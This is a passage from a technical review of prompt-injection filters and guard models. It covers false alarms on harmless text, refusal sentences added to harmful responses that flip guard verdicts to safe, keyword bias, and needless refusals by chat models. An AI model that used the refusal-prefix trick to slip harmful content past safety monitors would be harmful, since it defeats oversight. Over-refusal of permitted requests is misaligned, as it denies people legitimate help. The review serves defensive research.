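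To test the effect of position, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. The table shows how often the models gave no usable answer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Li and colleagues call these cases refusals, but they included every response from which they couldn't extract an answer.

| Model | Defence | Question 1: no answer | Question 2: no answer |
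|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because the Llama prompts put the second question in a separate input field, and these defences are meant to make a model ignore requests in that field. A model that skipped the question may have been working as intended. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same instruction block, so the 62.2% and 89.6% figures are much better evidence that the defended models ignore requests because they come later in the prompt. In a further test with five questions per prompt, the ordinary Mistral model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

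The evidence for a topic shortcut is weak. Li and colleagues argue that the defences' training data cover a narrow range of subjects, and they report that average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell by 9 to 19 points after defence training. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the fall could reflect general damage to the model. It could also reflect the position effect, because three of the four averages for defended models match those from the two-question test to within rounding, although the paper describes the topic test as using single questions.

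### Harmless prompts with attack vocabulary

Words like "ignore" are common in injection attacks across many datasets, so neither leaving out a dataset nor the retention score is likely to expose a filter that relies on them. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to detect this reliance. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attack data than in harmless data. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no particular connection to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around these words, and people checked the results. The final set has 339 prompts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

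The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of the prompts in NotInject, which contains no attacks, and ProtectAI v2, an open filter, flagged 43.4%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.3%, but it caught only 28.3% of real attacks in the same study. A low false-positive rate on NotInject therefore means little without a detection rate.

Newer filters do better but still perform poorly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset, then applied it to NotInject. ProtectAI v2 flagged 46.0% of the NotInject prompts, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19.2%, and the smaller version flagged 13.0%. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5 7B, flagged 2.9%. The judge also missed fewer direct attacks, 31% compared with 53% to 84% for the three filters.

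None of these figures shows that the trigger words caused the false alarms. Li and colleagues say that inserting a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%, but they got that number by comparing NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words with a separate set of ordinary prompts, which differ in other ways too. The large increases occurred only in filters, since the fine-tuned models flagged at most 15.9% of the NotInject prompts. Li and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they removed the trigger words from the same prompts.

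| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts: flagged | Three trigger words: flagged | Trigger words removed: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words explain about 30 of the 40 points by which NotInject exceeds the ordinary prompts for ProtectAI v2, but only 11 of 49 for Lakera Guard, a commercial filter. Something else about the prompts must explain the rest, perhaps their topics, GPT-4o-mini's style, or the broken sentences that deleting words can leave.

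Lakera Guard's result also conflicts with Li and Liu's original finding that it flagged 42 of all 339 prompts (12.4%). In the newer result, it flagged 66 of the three-word prompts alone (58.5%). The company may have changed the filter between the tests, or the researchers may have used different settings.

### Retraining on harmless look-alikes

Li and Liu also proposed a fix. They ran their own filter on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged as attacks. A single token can hardly be an attack, so these flags had to reflect biases. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and its detection of attacks rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

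This is a good result, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test prompts from similar instructions, so the improvement may not carry over to prompts from other sources. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) added harmless look-alikes to their filters' training data, which nearly eliminated false alarms on similarly constructed prompts. But on harmless prompts about security-related topics from public collections, the false-positive rate stayed well above their 10% target, and no threshold brought it to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. They did not test whether look-alikes drawn from those public collections would have helped.

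*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the filter from *InjecGuard* under a new name, PIGuard. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared it with 14 other released filters, setting each one's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, where attacks sit inside emails, tables and answers about code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which consists of tool outputs from a simulated AI agent.

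PIGuard's public training data contain 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which helps explain this difference. The filter was trained on attacks of the same kind, inserted into the same kinds of document, though not on the attacks used in the BIPIA test.

Liu then tested whether PIGuard detects attacks from its training data when they appear in an unfamiliar kind of text. PIGuard's training data also include 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into tool outputs from another agent benchmark, τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new, but there is no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it in the tool outputs.

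Layout affects false alarms too. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a confirmation that a password had been updated. Blocking every flagged output would have stopped 59.8% of the agent's tasks. In another set of AgentDojo outputs, removing the field names and leaving only the values cut the false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. This result is more direct evidence of a surface-form shortcut than a drop in performance from one benchmark to another, because the edit changed little besides the layout.

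Horizon-Labs, the best filter on both agent benchmarks, was trained on injections planted in documents and tool responses. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms at its default threshold. Liu found none of these benchmarks' attacks in the training sources he checked. The filter caught only 37.7% of the injections in BIPIA's emails, tables and code.

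## Guard models that rely on keywords and refusal phrases

A guard model checks a model's answer by reading the prompt and response together and deciding whether the response is harmful. Some guards also report whether the response is a refusal. This is a separate question, because a response can begin by declining and then supply everything the user asked for, and one that doesn't refuse can still be harmless.

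### Refusals in the training data

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audits two datasets that barely distinguish these questions. WildGuardMix is the training set for WildGuard, and GR-Train is the one for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table counts each dataset's responses to harmful prompts.

| Type of response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
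|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train are labeled "harmful". A rule that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would be right on 89% of the WildGuardMix responses and 93% of the GR-Train responses.

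The imbalance probably arises because developers often get the harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful responses from models without safety training, which tend to comply. Every label may be correct, but the training data contain almost no responses that combine refusal wording with harmful content. Training therefore rarely penalises a guard for treating a refusal sentence as proof that the rest of the response is safe.

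### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

Feng and colleagues ran an invariance test to find out whether guards learn this shortcut. They added one sentence to each harmful response and left the prompt and original text unchanged. The sentence was one of three polite refusals based on common phrasings in WildGuardMix. Since the harmful content was still there, the correct label was still "harmful".

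The controls were added sentences that contain no refusal: an unrelated fact, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an announcement that the requested information follows. The announcement is not quite neutral, since it could make a response look more harmful, but the other two are reasonable checks on whether adding any sentence at all would change the verdict.

Their main measure is the detection failure rate, DFR@3. It is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags in their original form but calls unharmful after at least one of the three refusals is added:

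DFR@3(s) = (1 / |D|) × Σ over x in D of [max over p of F(x, p, s)]

Here D is the set of all harmful responses in the test, p is one of the three refusals, and s is the position where it is added. F(x, p, s) is 1 if adding p to response x at position s changes the verdict from harmful to unharmful, and 0 otherwise. The denominator includes responses that the guard missed before any refusal was added. If a guard catches 70 of 100 harmful responses and the refusals flip 20 of those, DFR@3 is 20%, although the guard has lost 29% of its correct detections.

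The next table shows the results of adding sentences to the start of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest. The control rate uses the same formula, so the controls also get three chances to flip each verdict.

| Guard | Training data | Recall before | DFR@3, refusals | DFR@3, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
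| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

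Adding a refusal reversed more than half of WildGuard's correct detections, while the controls changed almost nothing. The two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it were only slightly more sensitive to refusals than to the controls, if at all.

Feng and colleagues suggest that Aegis2 helps because its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the harm, offer other help or redirect the conversation. This is plausible, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. The added responses teach a guard that a safe response need not be a refusal, but they don't directly correct the imbalance because they include no harmful responses that contain refusals. Retraining WildGuard with some harmful responses of this kind would be a better test of the explanation.

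The effect also occurs when the refusal comes later in the response. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard's failure rate was 18.86% with the refusal in the middle and 19.57% with it at the end. On the Aegis2 test set, it was between 54.82% and 59.39% at all three positions. Llama Guard 3 1B did worst when the refusal came last. It stopped catching 39.09% of the harmful responses in Aegis2, having originally caught only 48.73%.

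Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Averaged over both test sets and all three positions, the smaller model's failure rate was higher than the larger model's by 6.27 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard.

More complete refusals also flipped more of WildGuard's verdicts. A fragment that expressed no refusal flipped none, a very short refusal flipped 4.63%, and the full sentence flipped 21.35%. Adding an apology to the full sentence raised the share to 37.72%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard responds to how fully a sentence expresses refusal.

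But the more complete sentences are also closer to the stock phrases in WildGuardMix, so familiar wording could explain the same pattern. Six different full refusals each flipped between 7.12% and 37.72% of WildGuard's verdicts, which suggests that exact wording matters a great deal.

Mistaking these responses for real refusals does not fully explain why the guards' harm verdicts flipped. Five of the guards also label whether a response refuses, and if they had made that mistake, both labels should have changed together. When the harm verdict flipped, the refusal label also flipped in 61.6% of cases for WildGuard but only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

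### Suppressing the components that carry the shortcut

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They looked for a small set of attention heads and neurons that produce the mistaken verdicts. Attention heads move information between tokens, while neurons in separate layers transform the information at each token.

Every head and neuron gets a gate that is either open or closed, and training changes only the gates. The resulting mask, M, divides the components into a group to keep and a group to remove. Using only the components to keep, the guard should reproduce its original output on ordinary responses, half of them refusals. Using only the components to remove, it should reproduce its mistaken verdicts on up to 300 responses with an added refusal. (GuardReasoner needed a slightly different set-up because its written reasoning varies.) The quantity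 to minimise is

L = 10 × L_corr(M) + 1 × L_sc(1 − M) + 10 × L_sparse

where L_corr measures errors on the first task, L_sc measures errors on the second, and L_sparse penalises removing too many components. After training, the researchers permanently set the weights of the second group to zero. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components and adds no cost when the guard runs.

For the seven guards not trained on Aegis2 or its derivative, the masks reduced the mean failure rate with refusals at the start from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuardTest. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.72% to 2.85%, but GuardReasoner 1B's was still 11.70%. The masks also worked for refusals in the middle and at the end, even though the training examples included neither. On BeaverTails, which was not used to train the masks, the mean failure rate fell from 17.00% to 4.00%.

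The guards could still recognise real refusals. Among the five guards that label refusals, F1 for refusal detection changed by at most 2.11 points, and mean recall fell from 98.88% to 96.89%. The guards can therefore recognise refusals without some of the components that the shortcut uses. This shows that one can remove the shortcut and keep refusal recognition. But because the training explicitly rewarded this separation, the result does not show that the removed components have no other function.

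It also doesn't show that the repaired guards track meaning. The same three refusals were used to train and test the masks, so the results cover new positions and datasets but not new phrasings.

Another problem is that a guard can do better on any invariance test just by giving one verdict more often, in this case "harmful". The published scores imply that the false-positive rate of Llama Guard 3 1B on WildGuardTest rose from 5.6% to 11.9% after the repair. WildGuard's rose only from 2.1% to 3.3%, so its improvement is more convincing. It would help to lower each original guard's threshold until its false-positive rate matched the repaired version's, and then compare their failure rates.

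A low failure rate can also mean that a guard catches too little. When the researchers suppressed only neurons in WildGuard, DFR@3 fell to zero, but recall on unedited responses fell from 67.38% to 30.14%.

### Keyword bias in prompts

Tasawong and colleagues looked for shortcuts in how guards classify prompts. To find the words that WildGuard might associate with each label, they scored every word w and label y in its training data by local mutual information:

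LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The score is high for common words that occur disproportionately with one label. The words most associated with harmful prompts include "write", "create" and "the", which are typical of commands but unrelated to harm.

The researchers then built meaningless lists of up to 100 words from the harmful-associated vocabulary. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these lists as the lists grew longer, and flagged them more often than lists of random words. When the researchers added safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, WildGuard missed up to 20 and NemoGuard up to 135. Based on their recall on the unedited benchmark, they would have missed about 5 and 40, respectively, without the added words. The words clearly had some effect, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the prompts, and neither guard is likely to receive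 many such word lists in practice.

Tests on ordinary prompts give mixed evidence that guards rely on surface cues. The researchers ran six guards on six benchmarks: WildGuardTest, OR-Bench, OpenAI's moderation set, ToxicChat, XSTest and JailbreakBench. WildGuard's scores imply that it flagged about 45% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which are commands, but only about 1% of XSTest's, which are questions. A guard that associates commands with harm would be expected to show this pattern. But XSTest's harmful prompts contain even more safe-associated words than its harmless ones, and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts. A guard that mainly counted these words would have missed most of those prompts.

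XSTest is therefore an easy test of false alarms for guards trained on WildGuardMix. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% for one such guard, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for a successor. The difference is two of the 250 harmless prompts, and the F1 scores imply that the successor missed three more of the 200 harmful ones.

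Tasawong and colleagues also tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords with counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of each prompt, ran the guard on the result, and subtracted part of that score from the original:

f_CFI(X) = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's raw score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with the label being corrected. Shuffling is meant to destroy the meaning but keep the keywords, so that the score on the shuffled text estimates the keywords' effect. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

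| Words corrected for | α | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmful-associated | 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Harmful-associated | 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Safe-associated | 1.0 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Correcting for harmful-associated words reduced false alarms but increased the number of harmful prompts missed, and correcting for safe-associated words did the reverse. The best gain in F1 was only 1.2 points, perhaps partly because shuffling leaves some of the meaning intact. A shuffled request for help with a weapon still mentions the weapon, so the method subtracts useful evidence along with the shortcut. Moving the threshold would also trade recall against precision, and might have worked nearly as well.

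Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the problem should be fixed during training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard trained this way. For each narrow category of harm, the developers generated harmless prompts that share the topic and vocabulary of the harmful ones but have a legitimate purpose, such as legal or historical research. They also used the same role-play frames and text encodings for both kinds of prompt, so that the frames and encodings would not predict the label.

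Without this balance, an early version of the guard flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty, because the developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller released model has an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts. The guards it outperforms have different base models, and their training data differs in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the matched prompts contributed.

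### Harmless requests that resemble refused ones

A chat model that decides whether to refuse a request does much the same job as a guard model and can make the same mistakes. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) attributes both harmful answers and needless refusals to models relying on risky-sounding cues and neglecting the consequences of answering.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces needless refusals to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for a fake testimonial video includes a request for help making a video. Training a model to refuse the whole request can teach it to refuse the harmless part too.

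To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. They checked that GPT-4o would answer each rewritten request, then gave it to a Llama 3 model they had trained to refuse the originals. With 20% of the training weight on refusals and 80% on helpful answers, the model refused 71.37% of these harmless versions, up from 3.63% before training.

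Paraphrasing the requests while keeping the same people, things and actions hardly helped, and the model still refused 70.56% of them. Dropping one of these elements lowered the rate to 64.26%, and allowing GPT-4o to drop any of them lowered it to 45.38%. The model seems to have associated refusal more with the requests' subject than with their exact wording. Individual words could still matter, since the example paraphrase keeps the main nouns.

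They repaired this by training the model to answer the harmless versions while it learned to refuse the originals. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which developers often use to preserve helpfulness. The table shows the results for the same Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
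| Koala (ordinary requests): refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| GSM8K (school maths): refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| JailbreakBench (harmless): refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench (hard, harmless): refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful): not refused | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The harmless versions worked much better than Alpaca, even though there were far fewer of them. But the model still refused more than half of the harmless prompts that most resemble harmful ones, and it refused fewer of the harmful ones. The match to the original requests matters. Training on the versions with one element dropped raised refusals on Koala from 21.11% to 54.56%.

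These figures also depend on wording, because Xue and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases. A response that apologised and then gave harmful help would count as a refusal, which is the same error that Feng and colleagues found in guard models.

Stock phrases in the training responses can cause needless refusals as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the responses. The copy trained on responses that began with a refusal sentence and then explained the problem answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the copy trained on the explanations alone answered 71%. Safety was only slightly worse with the explanations alone, as compliance rose from 2% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and stayed at 2% on another.

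Putting the same friendly thank-you before every explanation lowered the share of answered XSTest prompts to 44%, almost as much as the refusal sentence did, so the refusal itself may not be the main cause. Perhaps any fixed opening gives the model a simple choice at the first word, which it can make using superficial features of the prompt.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only when the harmful request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. Across five words, the drop ranged from 6 to 16.5 percentage points compared with models whose refusal sentence was tied to one of the other words. There were only 50 test requests per word, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but the model answered fewer requests for all five words. This is better evidence of a learned keyword shortcut than a correlation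 in existing training data, because Kim and Kim created the association themselves.

Suppressing parts of the model is a riskier fix here than it was for guards. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that correct and mistaken refusals overlap only partly inside a Llama model, and that the pattern behind mistaken refusals varies with the task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. Suppressing a single refusal direction across all tasks removed more of the model's correct refusals than its mistaken ones. Suppression tailored to each task removed the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

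## Paraphrase tests of guard models

Feng and colleagues had to suspect that refusal phrases mattered before they could test for their effect. A paraphrase test can expose reliance on cues that nobody suspected, because each rewording changes many things at once. For the same reason, a flipped verdict doesn't show which change caused it. Sometimes the rewording has also changed the meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research tested six open guards this way: a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They presented the test in a 2025 workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, and added a training method in *Guarding the Meaning*.

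### Building the paraphrase sets

The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for hate-speech detection. One small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, did three jobs:

1. Write a response to each prompt.
2. Rephrase the response several times, keeping its meaning and tone.
3. Compare each paraphrase with the original and discard those that mean something different.

A guard then gave every remaining text a safety score from 0 to 1, with anything under 0.5 counted as unsafe. The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos report it separately for originals that the guard scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above).

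| Guard | Confidently unsafe: flipped | Ambiguous: flipped | Confidently safe: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

At first sight, these guard models are very reliable when they label a response safe with high confidence and very unreliable when they label one unsafe with high confidence.

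### The responses behind the percentages

Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses fall in each range, but they publish flip rates for two ways of dividing the responses, which leave few possible counts. All the rates for the smaller Llama Guard fit a total of 2,054 responses, of which 28 were confidently unsafe, 26 ambiguous and 2,000 confidently safe. With the same total, the larger Llama Guard has 18, 12 and 2,024. Its 50% flip rate for confidently unsafe responses is therefore nine out of 18, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 74%, and its 0.25% rate for confidently safe responses is five out of 2,024. Across all three ranges, at least one paraphrase flipped the label of only 24 responses (1.2%) for the larger guard and 57 (2.8%) for the smaller one.

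Unsafe labels are rare, which also explains part of the difference between the ranges. The larger Llama Guard labelled about 99% of the responses safe. If a guard assigned labels at random in that proportion and each response had 15 paraphrases, nearly every response labelled unsafe would have a paraphrase labelled safe, but only about 15% of those labelled safe would have one labelled unsafe. The real guard did much better, with flip rates of 59% for unsafe responses and 0.5% for safe ones when the responses are divided at a score of 0.5. Still, some difference would appear even if guards handled harmful and harmless responses equally well.

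The flip rate also grows with the number of paraphrases, because a single flip is enough for a response to count. If each of n paraphrases flips independently with probability q, the rate is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 2%, that is about 10% with five paraphrases and 26% with 15. Paraphrases of one response probably tend to flip together, so real rates would grow more slowly. Pinneri and Louizos don't say how many paraphrases each response had, which makes their rates hard to compare with others. The average share of paraphrases that flip would not have this problem.

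The paraphrases are another weakness, since the same 4B model wrote and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgement on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were very similar according to the human ratings, and it accepted 57% of all the very similar pairs. Its precision exceeded 90% only at confidence cut-offs so strict that it accepted at most 6.5% of the very similar pairs.

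The paraphrase sets are probably better than the 64% suggests. Only a quarter of the test pairs were very similar, and the proportion should be much higher among texts written as paraphrases. If four in five candidates were good and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, about 96% of the accepted paraphrases would be good. But one bad paraphrase can flip the result for a whole set, and about half of all sets of 15 would contain at least one.

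One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the meaning also changed, because the second sentence allows authorised people in. A model might also soften a hateful sentence while rephrasing it, in which case a change from unsafe to safe could be correct.

Two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked are more convincing. One contains ways of declining to answer, and the other contains ways of agreeing with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score of at least 0.959, but for some prompts a refusal's score differed from the standard refusal's by as much as 0.988. A bare refusal is harmless whatever the prompt, so the low scores are almost certainly mistakes, even if the refusals don't all mean exactly the same thing.

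### Training a guard to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. This is a form of consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply to chat models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They train a model to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant addition, such as a leading question or jailbreak text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the idea to other parts of a model's internal computation and to four more kinds of failure.

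In the chat-model version, the model's behaviour on the plain prompt can serve as the target. Pinneri and Louizos instead compute a target p̂ from the scores of the whole paraphrase set. If the n paraphrases have scores pᵢ, the loss is

L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This requires no human labels, but a guard that gives every text the same score has zero loss, so the choice of target matters a great deal.

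Training guards toward the average score across paraphrases produced some of the lowest flip rates. In the ambiguous range, the rate after training was 13.78% for the larger guards and 3.17% for the smaller ones. This was partly because the guards learned to score everything as safer. Guards score most text as safe, so a response with a low score often has paraphrases with much higher scores. These raise the average above the original score, and training then pushes the score up. Some guards ended up with no responses in the confidently unsafe range, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses labelled by people, fell slightly. Using the median also reduced accuracy.

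The method that Pinneri and Louizos recommend chooses the target in three steps:

1. Convert each score to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
2. Compute Bowley's skewness, (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the quartiles of the z values. It is positive when the higher scores are more spread out than the lower ones.
3. Use the 25th percentile as the target if the skewness is clearly positive, the 75th if it is clearly negative, and a point slightly below the middle, such as the 40th, if the scores are roughly symmetric.

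The table works through two invented sets of five scores.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Skewness | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Skew-aware target | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In set A, the guard labelled three of the five paraphrases unsafe. Training towards the average would teach it to label all five safe, while the skew-aware target teaches it to label all five unsafe. In set B, the skew-aware target overrides two unsafe labels. Pinneri and Louizos describe the method as conservative, but it mostly moves the guard's scores towards the larger cluster. If that cluster is wrong, training makes the guard give the wrong label more consistently.

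### What the training changed

Pinneri and Louizos report that the method reduced variability across paraphrases by about 58%. That number matches the six guards' average relative reduction in flip rate, where each guard's flip rate is a simple average over the three ranges. The smaller Llama Guard's 28 confidently unsafe responses therefore counted as much as its 2,000 confidently safe ones.

The next table groups the responses by the guard's label instead. Calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

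| Guard | Labelled unsafe: flipped | Labelled safe: flipped | BeaverTails accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
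| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

Flips became less common among responses labelled unsafe but more common among responses labelled safe for five of the six guards. Since nearly all responses are labelled safe, the total number with flips can rise even though the average flip rate over the three ranges falls. For the smaller Llama Guard, that average fell from 50.9% to 18.2%, but the number of responses with at least one flip rose from 57 to 89. Training moved many responses from the confidently safe range into the ambiguous one, where flips are common.

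The training may still have helped. Before training, the same guard labelled 39 responses unsafe, and only eight of those kept the label under every paraphrase. After training, it labelled 87 unsafe, and 55 kept the label. That is an improvement if those 55 responses are hateful, but no person labelled them, so we can't tell.

The average over ranges can be misleading because it can change even when no label does. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides every log-odds value by a constant. This moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can't change any label, as Pinneri and Louizos point out. It still lowered ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0%, only by moving responses between ranges.

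Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and the average change across all six was a gain of 1.6 percentage points (the 2.5% in the paper's abstract is a relative increase). Pinneri and Louizos argue that the guards must have learned better representations, since rescaling confidence can't change accuracy. But moving the threshold can change accuracy, and the smaller Llama Guard labels more than twice as many ToxiGen responses unsafe after training. A stricter threshold might have raised accuracy as much without the training. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below 50% on a two-way choice, so its greater consistency is of little use on this benchmark.

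Calibration improved for four guards and got worse for both versions of Granite Guardian, which had been the best calibrated. The largest reduction in calibration error in the table is about 35%, less than the "up to 40%" in the abstract. Guard calibration had a lot of room for improvement, since *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* had found that nine guards tended to be overconfident across 12 benchmarks.

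### Styles not used in training

A guard might learn to ignore only the kinds of rewording that Qwen produces. To check this, Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased responses in four styles not used in training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. They conclude that the gains carry over to these styles, but their results are mixed.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe: flipped | Ambiguous: flipped | Confidently safe: flipped |
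|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33% → 37.04% | 84.21% → 74.58% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85% → 27.27% | 91.30% → 82.26% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.00% → 16.67% | 68.94% → 72.03% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.27% → 16.67% | 88.08% → 78.39% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31% → 18.18% | 84.44% → 55.96% | 9.69% → 3.97% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55% → 25.00% | 90.70% → 56.34% | 11.52% → 10.18% |

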